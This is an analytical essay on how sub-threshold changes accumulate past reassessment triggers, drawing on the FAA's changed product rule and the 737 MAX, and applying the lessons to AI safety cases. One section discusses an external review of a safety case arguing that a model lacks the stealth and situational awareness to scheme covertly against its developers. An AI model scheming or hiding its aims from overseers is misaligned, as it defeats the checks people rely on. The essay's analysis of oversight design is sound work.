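# Small Changes That Add Up: Reassessment Triggers and Accumulated Modification in AI Systems

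## How a system can change greatly without ever being reassessed

Regulators and companies assess many kinds of systems before allowing their use, including aircraft, medical devices, nuclear plants and, more recently, AI systems. Each assessment covers one version of a system, but engineers keep changing the system afterwards, sometimes for decades, to fix faults, cut costs or add functions. Repeating the whole assessment after every change would take too long and cost too much, so approval schemes include a *reassessment trigger*, a rule that sets when an approved system must go through assessment again. A *sub-threshold change* is one that is too small, judged on its own, to set off the trigger. It gets a lighter check or none.

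Changes that are each too small to trigger a reassessment can add up. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), the proposal that led to aviation's changed product rule, describes this effect. Manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly altering old ones more often. Each altered aircraft might differ little from its "immediate predecessor", yet the series could end in a product with "substantial differences from the original". As a result, many newly built aircraft did not have to meet the more recent safety standards.

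The FAA also recorded a reason for having a threshold. Until the early 1940s, a US manufacturer that fitted an alternative engine had to apply for a whole new approval. Once safety standards began to change quickly, that burden could discourage manufacturers from making any changes, including ones that would have made the aircraft safer. A trigger that requires reassessment too readily can therefore reduce safety.

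### What an approval rests on

In many safety-critical industries, approval rests on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers commonly divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack". The evidence might be a set of test results. The argument links the evidence to the claim, in this case by giving reasons to think that the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

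Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which its makers freeze after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), fresh data and access to new tools. Each change can make old evidence worthless. The FAA's account suggests that the difference is more in pace than in kind, because aircraft designs also change gradually. A sharper difference is that the owner of an AI application often builds it on another company's model, which that company may update without telling anyone.

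A safety case can stop being true even if nothing breaks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind extended the argument to "immediate successors" of the model within four months. The reviewers objected that this boundary was informal and had no measurable criterion. They wrote that even a well-built case "degrades silently" unless it states explicitly when it would cease to hold and lists the events that would require a new assessment. They wanted the conditions defined by model version, setting of use and level of capability.

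### The five parts of a trigger

Any reassessment trigger has five parts: a point of comparison, a thing to count, a threshold, a reset and someone who decides. Its drafters may not have written them all down.

A reviewer usually compares a new version with either its *predecessor*, the version immediately before it, or the *reference version*, the last one that went through a full assessment. The reference version stays fixed while later versions replace one another. Engineers find it convenient to compare with the predecessor because they have just been working on it and know exactly what they changed. To compare with the reference version, they may need to keep an old system running, or at least keep its test results in a form they can still use.

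Triggers vary much more in what they count. A trigger can be based on a measured effect, such as an error rate or a score on a test of dangerous skills, on an input, such as the amount of extra training, or on a legal consequence. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes that could qualify, including a new source of data and a change in human oversight. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, treat better prompts and added tools as changes to the system around a model, not to the model itself. A trigger that counts only changes to the model would therefore miss them, even though they may raise the model's performance.

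A threshold can be a number or a type of change. In 1997, for example, US rules required a new approval for any change in an aeroplane's number of engines. Other triggers use adjectives such as "material" or "significant", and applying them takes judgement. Somebody has to choose a numerical threshold, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They decline to propose a figure and describe the choice as mostly a matter of policy.

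A *reset* sets the count of accumulated change back to zero and fixes a new reference version. A full reassessment is the obvious candidate for a reset, but if something less demanding also qualifies, a system can change greatly without ever being reassessed.

By design, outside assessors do not see most changes below the reassessment threshold, so the developer normally makes the first judgement about whether a change crosses it. The developer also wants to ship the change. *Lessons from External Review* points out that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can lower the quality of safety cases that developers write for themselves. The same incentives have at least as much room to influence a decision that no new safety case is needed.

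As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, Google DeepMind assesses a model's risk at first external release and again if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The trigger identifies what to measure, but its threshold rests on the words "meaningful" and "material", and the company decides whether a change meets it. The passage does not specify whether a capability must be new relative to the last release or to the last version the company assessed, or when that baseline resets. The stated reason for the trigger, that a material change may have undermined the justification for accepting the model's risks, is a good one, but a long run of immaterial changes could undermine that justification just as well.

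### Ten updates of 3%

Suppose a developer measures a safety-related quantity, such as the share of hazardous requests that a system carries out, and a 10% rise triggers a full reassessment. Each of the next ten updates multiplies the quantity by 1.03. The table sets the starting level at 100. The reference version in the last column changes only after the trigger has led to a full reassessment.

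| Update | Level | Rise over predecessor | Rise over reference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.0 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 3% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 3% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 3% | 12.6%: reassessment |
| 5 | 115.9 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 119.4 | 3% | 6.1% |
| 7 | 123.0 | 3% | 9.3% |
| 8 | 126.7 | 3% | 12.6%: reassessment |
| 9 | 130.5 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 134.4 | 3% | 6.1% |

A reviewer who compares each version with its predecessor sees ten increases of 3% and never orders a reassessment, although the quantity has risen by 34% (more than 30% because each increase builds on the ones before). A reviewer who compares each version with a fixed reference version orders a reassessment at the fourth update and another at the eighth.

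Lowering the threshold does not fix the problem with comparing each update only to its predecessor. At a threshold of 2%, every update in the table would trigger a reassessment, but the developer could avoid this by splitting each update into two releases of about 1.5%. This can also happen unintentionally, since a team that moves from quarterly to weekly releases will make smaller changes in each one. Splitting updates does not help avoid reassessment when each release is compared to a fixed reference version, because the measured change then depends on how much the system has changed since that version, not on the number of releases.

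The reset can undo this advantage. If the developer runs a brief internal check after every third update and treats the version that passes as the new reference version, the count climbs to 9.3%, drops to zero, and climbs again, while the total change reaches 34% without one full reassessment. The trigger nominally still uses a fixed reference, but it has become a predecessor comparison with slightly longer steps.

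In this example, all the steps go in the same direction. When some steps undo others, net change and total change differ. *Net change* is the difference between the current version and the reference version. *Total change* is the sum of the sizes of all the steps since the reference version, including steps that cancel out. If a score goes up 6 points, down 6, up 6 and down 6, the net change is zero and the total change is 24 points. Net change can never exceed total change.

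Whether to count net or total change depends on the risk in question. If harm depends on the current value of the measured quantity, net change is the right count, and a system that has returned to its starting value needs no reassessment for that reason. But four successive alterations may have had side effects that nobody measured, so the system may be different even if its score has returned to 50. Total change picks up that kind of disturbance, but it also picks up measurement noise, because random variation in a test adds to the total at every step. A trigger based on total change alone would eventually fire on a system that nobody had altered in any way that mattered.

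### Why "not significantly different" does not carry over

"Not significantly different from" is not a *transitive* relation. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C, as "taller than" does. Comparing each version with its predecessor seems reasonable because people assume transitivity without noticing. They wrongly infer that if version 1 is not significantly different from version 0, version 2 is not significantly different from version 1, and so on, then the latest version cannot be significantly different from version 0.

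*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) worked this out for preferences. Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive. Luce's counterexample, reproduced in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010), concerns someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose there are 401 cups, the first with one cube's weight of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more, so that the last has five. Nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube, so the drinker is indifferent between any cup and the next, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

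Luce called the resulting structure a *semiorder*. Its simplest form, for a finite set of options, comes from a theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes. Give every option x a value u(x), and let δ be a fixed positive number, the just noticeable difference. The person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

and is indifferent when the two values lie within δ of each other. (Luce's own version lets the just noticeable difference vary with the level of u.) A percentage trigger has the same form, with u as the logarithm of the measured quantity and δ as the logarithm of 1.10.

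By the same formula, if x is noticeably better than y and y is noticeably better than z, then x beats z by more than 2δ, so verdicts of "significantly different" can be chained when they point the same way. Verdicts of "no significant difference" can't be chained, because n of them in a row guarantee only that the two ends lie within n times δ of each other. With a 10% trigger, ten updates that each raise a quantity by just under 10% could bring it to nearly 2.6 times its starting level. Statisticians who study drug trials use the term "bio-creep" for a similar decline through a series of replacements, each judged not much worse than the last.

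Luce's drinker only tastes, but Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer adds a decision and a payment at each step, which brings it closer to the position of someone approving updates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man wearing an electrical device with 1001 settings, numbered 0 to 1000. Each setting raises the current by so little that he cannot tell it from the one before, but the high settings are excruciating. Once a week he may try out and compare all the settings, after which he returns to his current one and decides whether to move up by one. If he does, he receives $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He prefers the higher of any two neighbouring settings, since it feels the same and pays more. He also prefers setting 0 to setting 1000, whatever the money. If he follows his preference for the next setting each week,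 he ends up in pain that he would give up his whole fortune to escape.

The weekly trial is the telling detail. The self-torturer has all the information he needs, including how his present setting feels beside setting 0. It does not help him, because the choice in front of him is always between two neighbours. An organisation can be in the same position if it faithfully publishes long-run comparisons with the original version while its approval decisions turn on the latest step. (In one respect software is kinder than Quinn's device: a developer can usually go back to an older version, at least until customers have come to depend on the new one.)

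Some philosophers deny that neighbouring settings are really alike. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, report an argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. Suppose the man describes each setting many times, in words such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Because the two ends of the scale are plainly different, some neighbours must differ in how often he uses each description. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. He should take that as evidence of more pain, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the extra money. Applied to updates, the argument supports testing with a bigger sample, which makes δ smaller.

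The advice is sound, but Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a case it does not cover. Suppose that each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing a dangerous mutation. Every choice to smoke one more is then identical to the last, and no measurement will identify the cigarette at which to stop. Updates can pose the same problem. If each one independently has a 1% chance of introducing a serious hidden fault, the tenth looks no worse than the first, but the chance that at least one of the ten has introduced such a fault is almost 10%, and after fifty updates it is about 40%. Only a trigger based on the number of updates will catch this accumulated risk.

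Quinn's puzzle also bears on where to put the threshold. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* quotes Quinn's observation that nobody could find by experiment a first setting that the man likes less than 0. Any stopping point he picks will look arbitrary beside its neighbours. Any developer whose update falls just over a threshold can rightly make the same complaint, that the last update was nearly as large, but this is not a reason to have no threshold.

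### Four routes past a test of single changes

The simplest way for a system to change greatly without being reassessed is through repeated steps in one direction, as in the 3% example. Measuring change against a fixed reference version solves this problem, but there are three other ways a system can still change greatly without setting off the trigger.

A system can change slightly in many respects at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two ways to combine the changes in a model's capability scores into one distance: adding up the absolute differences, or taking the largest single difference. If one update raises capability A by 3 points and the next raises capability B by 4, the sum of the differences from the original is 7, which matches the total of the two steps, while the largest difference is 4. If twenty capabilities each move by 2 points, the sum is 40 but the largest difference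 is still 2, so a trigger set at 5 on the largest difference would not fire, even when the system is compared with a fixed reference. The study recommends the sum for this reason. However, the sum gives 2 points of skill at summarising text the same weight as 2 points of skill at designing pathogens. It also accumulates small random errors as more capabilities are included, because absolute differences cannot cancel out. A single dangerous capability probably needs its own limit alongside the sum.

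Changes can also interact. Suppose that one team's update adds 2 points to a risk score and another team's update also adds 2, but the two together add 13 because the second lets the system use what it learned from the first. If each team tests only its own change against the version now in service, each reports 2 points and stays under a threshold of 10. Testing the merged system would show the 13-point increase, even against that same version. In aviation, the FAA held applicants responsible for showing that the entire altered product complied, since a change may affect areas that nobody touched. It let them keep old evidence for any area where the change had not invalidated it, which is sensible but relies on someone knowing how far the effects of the change extend.

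Finally, a change can undermine an assumption in the system's safety case without affecting any measured quantity. Suppose the safety case assumes that a person reads each output before anyone acts on it. The staff can read 96 outputs a day, and the system produces 60. Each update makes the system slightly faster, adding 10 outputs a day. After the fourth update it produces 100 a day, and some go out unread. The outputs are no worse than before, so a trigger based on errors per output does not fire, whichever earlier version it uses for comparison.

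The Google DeepMind safety case relies heavily on an assumption of this kind, that the model lacks enough skill at stealth, or enough awareness of its own situation, to scheme successfully. *Lessons from External Review* points out that some of the underlying abilities also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to strengthen them while the safety case is in force. Its reviewers therefore wanted the case to include a sub-argument setting out what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, proposes a more general remedy. Developers would tie each change to the claims, assumptions and tests it affects, and repeat those tests without recertifying everything. This takes less work than a full reassessment and is better targeted than a percentage,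 but it works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down.

### When the surroundings change and the system does not

All four routes start with a change to the system, but a safety case can also fail when the system stays the same and its environment changes. For example, criminals may work out a new method of attack, or a rival's product may give them a better tool. Comparing versions does not reveal this failure, because the current version is identical to both its predecessor and the reference version, so net and total change are both zero. The EU definition of a substantial modification does not cover this case either, because it requires a change to the AI system.

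A written list of assumptions is useful here too, because the change is that an assumption has stopped being true. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on estimating the risks of AI, proposes a register that records each assumption behind a risk estimate, the evidence for it and the degree of confidence in it. When news arrives, the people who maintain the estimate can look up which assumptions it threatens. Plausible triggers in the report include the release of a significantly more capable model, a documented attack of a new kind and the failure of a core assumption. The participants did not agree on how often to update, but they broadly agreed that a fixed calendar should not be the only trigger, because it is too slow when things change quickly and wastes effort when little changes. A calendar is still useful as a backstop, since it is the only trigger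 that works when nobody has noticed a change.

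## How aviation's changed product rule counts earlier changes

A *type certificate* is an aviation authority's approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. To obtain one, the applicant shows that the design meets its *certification basis*, a set of airworthiness requirements, each at a stated amendment. Authorities keep revising the requirements, so two compliant aircraft can meet versions of the same fuel tank requirement written decades apart.

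Until 2000, US manufacturers that altered an approved design could usually certify the altered version under the requirements that applied to the original. They had to meet current requirements throughout the design only if the change was extensive enough to need a new type certificate. With the changed product rule, the FAA tries to close this gap by judging each new change together with earlier ones.

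### The 1997 proposal and the 2000 rule

In its 1997 proposal, the FAA gave two examples of what the old arrangement allowed. In the first, the holder of a jet airliner's type certificate amended it repeatedly, until the aircraft was about 40% longer than the original model and had a maximum takeoff weight 92% higher. The FAA had found each change too small by itself to require a new certificate. The second example was a small aircraft that originally had two piston engines. Successive changes gave it turboprop engines, a longer and taller fuselage, different landing gear, a modified wing and 42% more takeoff weight. Companies other than the certificate holder made most of these changes under *supplemental type certificates*, which approve a change to an existing design, so a rule that counted only the certificate holder's changes would have missed most of them.

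The FAA did not regard long-lived designs as unsafe. It observed that in practice they had features that addressed the intent of most current standards, although the procedure did not require this. It also thought that people paid too much attention to whether an aircraft's certificate was new or amended, when the important thing was whether the standards it met were as high as practicable. This explains why the rule usually brings in newer requirements for part of an aircraft and rarely leads to a full reassessment.

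The final rule, which the FAA issued in June 2000, required applicants to start from the requirements in force on the date of application and justify using anything older. Previously, they could start from the old requirements unless the FAA found a reason to impose newer ones. More than half of the roughly 90 comments on the proposal concerned small aircraft and the companies that modify them, and the FAA still let applicants start from the old requirements for aeroplanes of 6,000 pounds or less. The new rule became mandatory for airliners in December 2001.

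The core of the rule is in two sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations, whose online edition is the eCFR. Section 21.19 (eCFR, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*) requires a new type certificate when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it calls for "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The FAA calls this a *substantial change*. Section 21.101 (eCFR, *Changes to Type Certificates*) covers changes below that level. The change and the areas it affects must meet current requirements, with some exceptions. The broadest exception is for a change that the FAA finds not to be *significant*. The trigger is cumulative because the FAA must consider the change "in context with all previous relevant design changes" when it decides this.

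### Adding earlier changes to the new one

The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (Advisory Circular 21.101-1B, 2016) sets out the procedure in eight steps. The circular is guidance, and applicants may propose another method, but those who use the circular's method must follow all of it.

The applicant first identifies the *baseline product*, the exact configuration of the aircraft it intends to change, including modifications already approved for it. A model name is not enough, because manufacturers choose names for business reasons and very different aircraft can share one. The baseline is normally the design just before the change.

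The FAA compensates for the weakness of a predecessor comparison by having the applicant add back "relevant" earlier changes, meaning those whose effects accumulate with those of the new proposal. The circular's examples are successive increases in thrust, incremental increases in weight and a fuselage lengthened section by section.

In the circular's example, an applicant proposes to raise an aircraft's weight by 5%. Earlier changes raised it by 4% and 3%, and neither led to an upgrade of the certification basis. The FAA adds the three figures and treats the new proposal as an increase of about 12% (12.5% if compounded).

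The 12% is only an input to the classification, which comes later and depends largely on judgement. But where the FAA has set a numerical threshold, adding up earlier changes can decide the classification. Its list of significant changes for small aeroplanes includes a rise of more than 10% in the maximum difference between cabin and outside air pressure. Three rises of 4% would each fall short of that, but together they come to 12.5%. The circular's examples of accumulating effects are all increases, so their net and total changes are practically the same. They don't show whether a manufacturer that had since removed some weight could subtract it.

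The count starts from the last upgrade of the requirements for the area that the proposed change affects, not from the original aircraft. Suppose the manufacturer in the weight example had upgraded the relevant requirements when it made the 4% increase. That increase would be left out, and the new proposal would count as 3% plus 5%, or about 8%. Because each upgrade applies to a particular area, different parts of one aircraft can have different reference versions, so the wing's count might start in a different year from the cabin's.

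This reset is hard to abuse because the applicant must meet newer requirements to get it. A finding that a change was not significant does not reset the count. An applicant can also voluntarily adopt a later amendment, but the FAA's *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017), an order to its staff, forbids any later return to the earlier amendment for that area.

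One ambiguity remains. In the circular the count restarts when the applicant has "upgraded" the certification basis, whereas the staff order defines relevant earlier changes as those since the FAA last applied the *latest* regulations. The two can differ, because the FAA sometimes lets an applicant move to an intermediate amendment, newer than the old one but not current. By the circular's wording such a move seems to restart the count, and by the order's definition it seems not to. (Elsewhere the order uses the circular's wording, so this may be loose drafting.)

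Regulators disagreed from the beginning about the starting point for counting changes. The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority argued for the original design standard of the product first certificated. The FAA, following its industry advisory committee, decided that applicants should go back to the latest certification basis instead. There is a good argument for the FAA's choice. Once a manufacturer has shown that a heavier wing meets newer requirements, the FAA has evidence about that wing and less reason to keep counting from the lighter one.

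The British position also has merit. Suppose a manufacturer raises an aircraft's weight by 15% five times and brings every affected area up to newer requirements each time. The count never exceeds 15%, even though the last aircraft weighs twice as much as the first. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *CPR ARC Phase 2 final addendum* (2026) lists a working group on a "reference type design", so the question is open again.

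### Substantial, significant or neither

After adding in the earlier changes, the applicant checks whether the total change is substantial. The FAA considers a change substantial when most of the existing proof of compliance no longer applies, so that engineers could not use the old models and methods to argue that the new aircraft is similar enough to the old one. A single change or a series of changes can have this effect. The circular is not quite consistent, because it also describes a substantial change as one that makes the product sufficiently different from its "predecessor", which is the comparison the cumulative count is supposed to improve on.

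In 2000 the FAA stopped automatically requiring a new certificate for certain changes, such as a change in the number of engines, because it had granted so many exemptions. In the 1980s, for example, it exempted three applicants who wanted to convert three-engined Boeing 727s to two engines, on condition that the affected areas met current requirements. The threshold has moved from a fixed list towards case-by-case judgement, although the circular still gives a change in the number of engines as an example of a substantial change for small aeroplanes.

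If the change is not substantial, the applicant can end the classification by agreeing to meet the latest requirements. If it does not agree, it sorts its changes into groups of related changes. Changes are related if one cannot exist without another or is a prerequisite for another. For example, an airline that wants more seats may need a longer fuselage, which adds weight and so requires more thrust. These changes form one group. New cockpit electronics fitted at the same time form a separate group because they serve a different purpose. A new cabin interior belongs with the longer fuselage because cabin length affects how passengers get out in an emergency.

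The FAA then judges each group by three criteria, any one of which makes it significant:

- The aircraft no longer has the same general configuration, as when a conventional tail becomes a T-shaped one.
- The manufacturer has abandoned the original principles of construction, for example by replacing metal with composites in the primary structure.
- The assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Pressurising an unpressurised fuselage does this, and so does operating a landplane from water.

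The regulation covers configuration and construction in a single clause. The 2000 text joined them with "and", so, read literally, a design had to lose both for the clause to apply. The version now in force uses "or".

The criterion about assumptions is the broadest. It serves the same purpose for aircraft as a written list of assumptions does for a safety case. The staff order defines these assumptions to include design methods, the limits of speed, altitude and weight within which the aircraft may fly, its role or mission, and pilot training where necessary. A change that affects one of these assumptions is not automatically significant, because all three criteria apply to the whole product. A major change to one system typically does not meet them unless it alters how the aircraft performs or operates.

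| Class | Effect | Examples for small aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Existing requirements may continue, if adequate | Small changes to a wingtip or winglet |
| Significant | Latest requirements for the change and affected areas, subject to exceptions | Adding winglets; a new flight control concept such as fly-by-wire |
| Substantial | New type certificate | Moving the wing from high to low; going from all metal to all composite |

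The applicant proposes the grouping and the classification, and the FAA makes the final decision. Under the circular, significance depends only on how much the design has changed, so neither may classify a change as significant because an important new requirement has appeared in the meantime. In 2000 the FAA had taken a somewhat different position, suggesting that an amended requirement might be a sign that the old certification assumptions were no longer valid.

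### Exceptions and the final certification basis

A significant change must meet the latest requirements, and so must every area it affects, including areas that nobody has modified. If a manufacturer adds a fuel tank and a new fuel conditioning unit, the existing tanks become part of a system that behaves differently, so the whole fuel system may have to comply. Unaffected areas can keep their old requirements.

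For affected areas, the applicant can still ask to use an older amendment on either of two grounds. One is that complying with the latest amendment would not contribute materially to safety. In an example from the circular, a manufacturer adds winglets to an airliner and needs a few new fasteners in the wing fuel tank. The latest requirement calls for structural protection against lightning. The proposed fasteners have sealed caps, which exceed the older standard but do not meet the latest one. The FAA may accept them if the applicant shows that full compliance would add little to safety.

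Service experience can support the same argument. The FAA sees little sense in redesigning something well understood, with a good record, merely to satisfy a new standard. One commenter on the 1997 proposal objected that some requirements deal with very rare failures, and that an older version may not have flown long enough to experience one, particularly if its apparent record includes the uneventful flights of a newer version that already complies. The FAA replied that an applicant would have to rely on the experience of the version it was changing. This excludes the newer version's flights, but a short record with no accidents is still weak evidence about a very rare failure.

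The other ground is that compliance would be impractical, meaning its cost would be out of proportion to the safety gained. The company's size and wealth are not supposed to matter. The FAA admits that clear criteria for this judgement are difficult to specify, which makes it the least clearly defined part of the procedure.

Finally, the FAA checks that the resulting certification basis is adequate for every class of change. Suppose a manufacturer fits an electronic air data display to an old airliner. The change is not significant, but the aircraft's certification basis predates any requirement to protect such equipment from lightning and strong radio fields. The FAA will require the protection anyway. This check does not depend on the count of earlier changes, and it catches new kinds of equipment that a measure of accumulated change would miss.

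### Planned series and inherited exceptions

If the FAA counted only past changes, a manufacturer could split a large change into stages and have the early ones classified while the total was still small. Under paragraph 5.13 of the circular, an applicant that plans to reach its goal through several changes in sequence should tell the FAA when it makes the first application and describe the combined effect of all of them. The FAA then classifies the whole plan. If it later discovers that an application belongs to an undeclared sequence, it reconsiders the classification and treats the changes as one related group.

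The duty to declare a planned series of changes depends on intention, which the FAA cannot observe directly, but the power to reclassify changes gives companies less reason to conceal their plans. The staff order applies the same principle when different companies carry out the stages. Paragraph 5.13 does not require companies to declare an unplanned series, so the FAA has to rely on the backward-looking count of earlier changes in those cases.

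The same paragraph gives an example of how the count treats exceptions. A type certificate covers the original X-100, the X-200 derived from it, and the X-300 derived from the X-200. An applicant proposes a change to the X-300. The reviewers find that one requirement in the X-300's certification basis is still at the amendment that applied to the X-100. The requirement concerns damage tolerance, a structure's ability to stay safe with cracks or other damage until an inspection finds them. The FAA had granted an exception when the manufacturer developed the X-200, and the X-300 inherited it.

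The applicant must now consider the new change together with the changes that produced the X-200 and the X-300, so far as they relate to damage tolerance, and determine whether the design has to meet the newer requirement. Changes are measured from the X-100 for this requirement, but would be measured from the X-300 for a requirement that the manufacturer had upgraded with that model. An exception therefore postpones the newer requirement, but earlier changes still count in later assessments, and each further related change makes the exception harder to defend.

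### What can still escape

The rule counts earlier changes only when an applicant proposes a *major* change. Section 21.93 defines a *minor* change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. The FAA automatically treats minor changes as not significant, and section 21.95 lets it approve them before receiving any supporting data. If a manufacturer added 0.3% to an aircraft's weight twenty times, and each addition passed as minor, the aircraft would end up 6.2% heavier without anyone having applied the cumulative test. A later major change might bring those additions into the count, since the regulation refers to "all previous relevant design changes" without excluding minor ones.

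Sorting changes into groups leaves another gap, because the FAA evaluates each unrelated group separately. An aircraft could change a little in its cockpit, cabin, engines and landing gear, receive four findings of "not significant", and still be quite a different machine. The FAA warns in an appendix to the circular that combinations of individual changes may alter a classification, but the test of significance has no step for adding unrelated groups together. The analysis of affected areas offers some protection, since it should reveal where one change disturbs another. The FAA also recognises that supplemental type certificates may be incompatible when a manufacturer combines them. If fixing this requires a further major change, that change goes through the full procedure.

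The FAA sees even less when it authorises a company to carry out certification work on its behalf. Some of these delegated projects do not require a notification letter to the FAA. The staff order classes them in advance as not significant, provided that the company has followed its approved procedures, and the FAA office that normally makes the final finding does not make one. This is reasonable for routine work, but it means that the company's own staff are the people most likely to notice that a routine project is the latest of many.

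The rule's largest gap, which is deliberate, is that an area no change affects can keep its original requirements indefinitely, and an affected area can keep them for as long as the exceptions apply. In its comments on the proposal, the British authority objected that being a changed product should not entitle an aircraft to outdated standards forever. Another commenter suggested that the FAA review such exceptions every ten years and give manufacturers three years to update newly built aircraft. The FAA declined, reasoning that the passage of time is no reason to revisit a finding that a change does not affect an area.

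The FAA clarified the limits of the rule in 2012. The 2000 text had required applicants to show that the "changed product" complied, which could suggest the entire aircraft. The amendment replaced this with the change and the areas it affects. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the purpose had always been to evaluate a change and its effects, not to certify the whole product again. A manufacturer that keeps building an old design unaltered therefore never triggers the rule, however much the requirements have advanced. The FAA can deal with that case in other ways, chiefly by applying requirements retroactively to aircraft already in production or service, but it must decide on each requirement separately.

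## Why aviation is reconsidering the point of comparison

Under its existing procedure, the FAA compares a new change with the design just before it and adds in earlier changes of the same kind. Regulators began to doubt that this was enough after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Legally, the MAX was a change to an aircraft the FAA had first approved in the 1960s.

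### The 737 MAX

The FAA issued the 737's type certificate in 1967. Boeing added each later version to the same certificate, and in 2012 it applied to add the MAX. The FAA classified the MAX as a significant change but not a substantial one, so Boeing did not need a new certificate and could seek exceptions from newer requirements.

One exception concerned how the aircraft warns its pilots. Most modern airliners collect warnings on a single display and rank them by urgency. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), the FAA accepted that fitting such a system to the MAX would be impractical. The aircraft kept the older arrangement of separate lights and sounds.

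The MAX has larger engines than the version before it, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is high, the engines produce extra lift that tends to push it higher. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessor, so it added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down.

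Boeing expanded MCAS during development. It first designed the function for extreme high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots almost never fly. MCAS could then move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and only when one measurement showed a high nose angle and another showed a strong g-force. In 2016 Boeing extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A single faulty sensor could now set MCAS off, as happened in both crashes. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft, and MCAS's ability to reset and push the nose down repeatedly as the second.

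In June 2019 the FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight control system. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the changed product rule worked for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human factors. An applicant could study each changed area and its surroundings without analysing interactions across the whole aircraft.

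MCAS illustrated the problem because, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*, nobody had evaluated it as a complete and integrated function. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported the panel's finding that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about it. The FAA's role was also small. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that the Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf faced "undue pressures."

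The MAX does not clearly support changing the point of comparison. MCAS grew within a single project, between application and approval, so counting changes from an older 737 would not have revealed its growth. Comparing the final MCAS with the version Boeing's engineers had originally assessed for safety would have. The case for whole-aircraft review is stronger, because an older point of comparison might have led the FAA to call the MAX a substantial change. Boeing would then have had to show that the entire aircraft, including its warning system, met current requirements. Nobody can say whether that work would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

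### Section 117 and the reference type design

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 117, on the changed product rule, directed the FAA to have changes evaluated from the perspective of the whole aircraft, to develop objective criteria for significant and substantial changes, and to consider whether a time limit on amending certificates would improve safety. The Act also required the FAA to work with foreign regulators, according to a US paper from the EPA (2024), and the FAA set up an International Authorities Working Group.

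In December 2022, the working group's report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations*, proposed a *reference type design* against which the FAA would judge whether a change is substantial. This would normally be the design the FAA originally certified, and it would stay in place as the manufacturer added new versions. The FAA would still start from the baseline product, usually the design just before the change, to judge whether a change is significant.

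The working group presented this as the original intent of section 21.19, the rule on when a change needs a new certificate. In practice, applicants had compared their changes with the baseline product for both purposes. The group would let a manufacturer add a later reference design, and so restart the comparison, only if it showed that the whole aircraft met the version of every requirement in force on the application date.

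In April 2024 the FAA chartered a committee to work out the details. Its 23 voting members came from manufacturers, trade associations and companies that modify aircraft, and regulators took part as observers. In its final report that December, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) generally opposed any reference design that differed from the baseline product. It drafted recommendations only on the assumption that the FAA would adopt the idea anyway.

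The committee's main argument was that the working group's proposal could discourage manufacturers from updating their aircraft. Suppose a manufacturer has brought an aircraft up to nearly all current requirements but keeps to an older version of one, because the newer version would add little safety. Under the proposal, that aircraft could not become a reference design. The manufacturer would gain nothing in later comparisons from the other updates, so it might not make them. The committee also pointed out that many existing products would be near or over the threshold on the day the new rule took effect, which would wipe out much of the value of the money already spent developing them.

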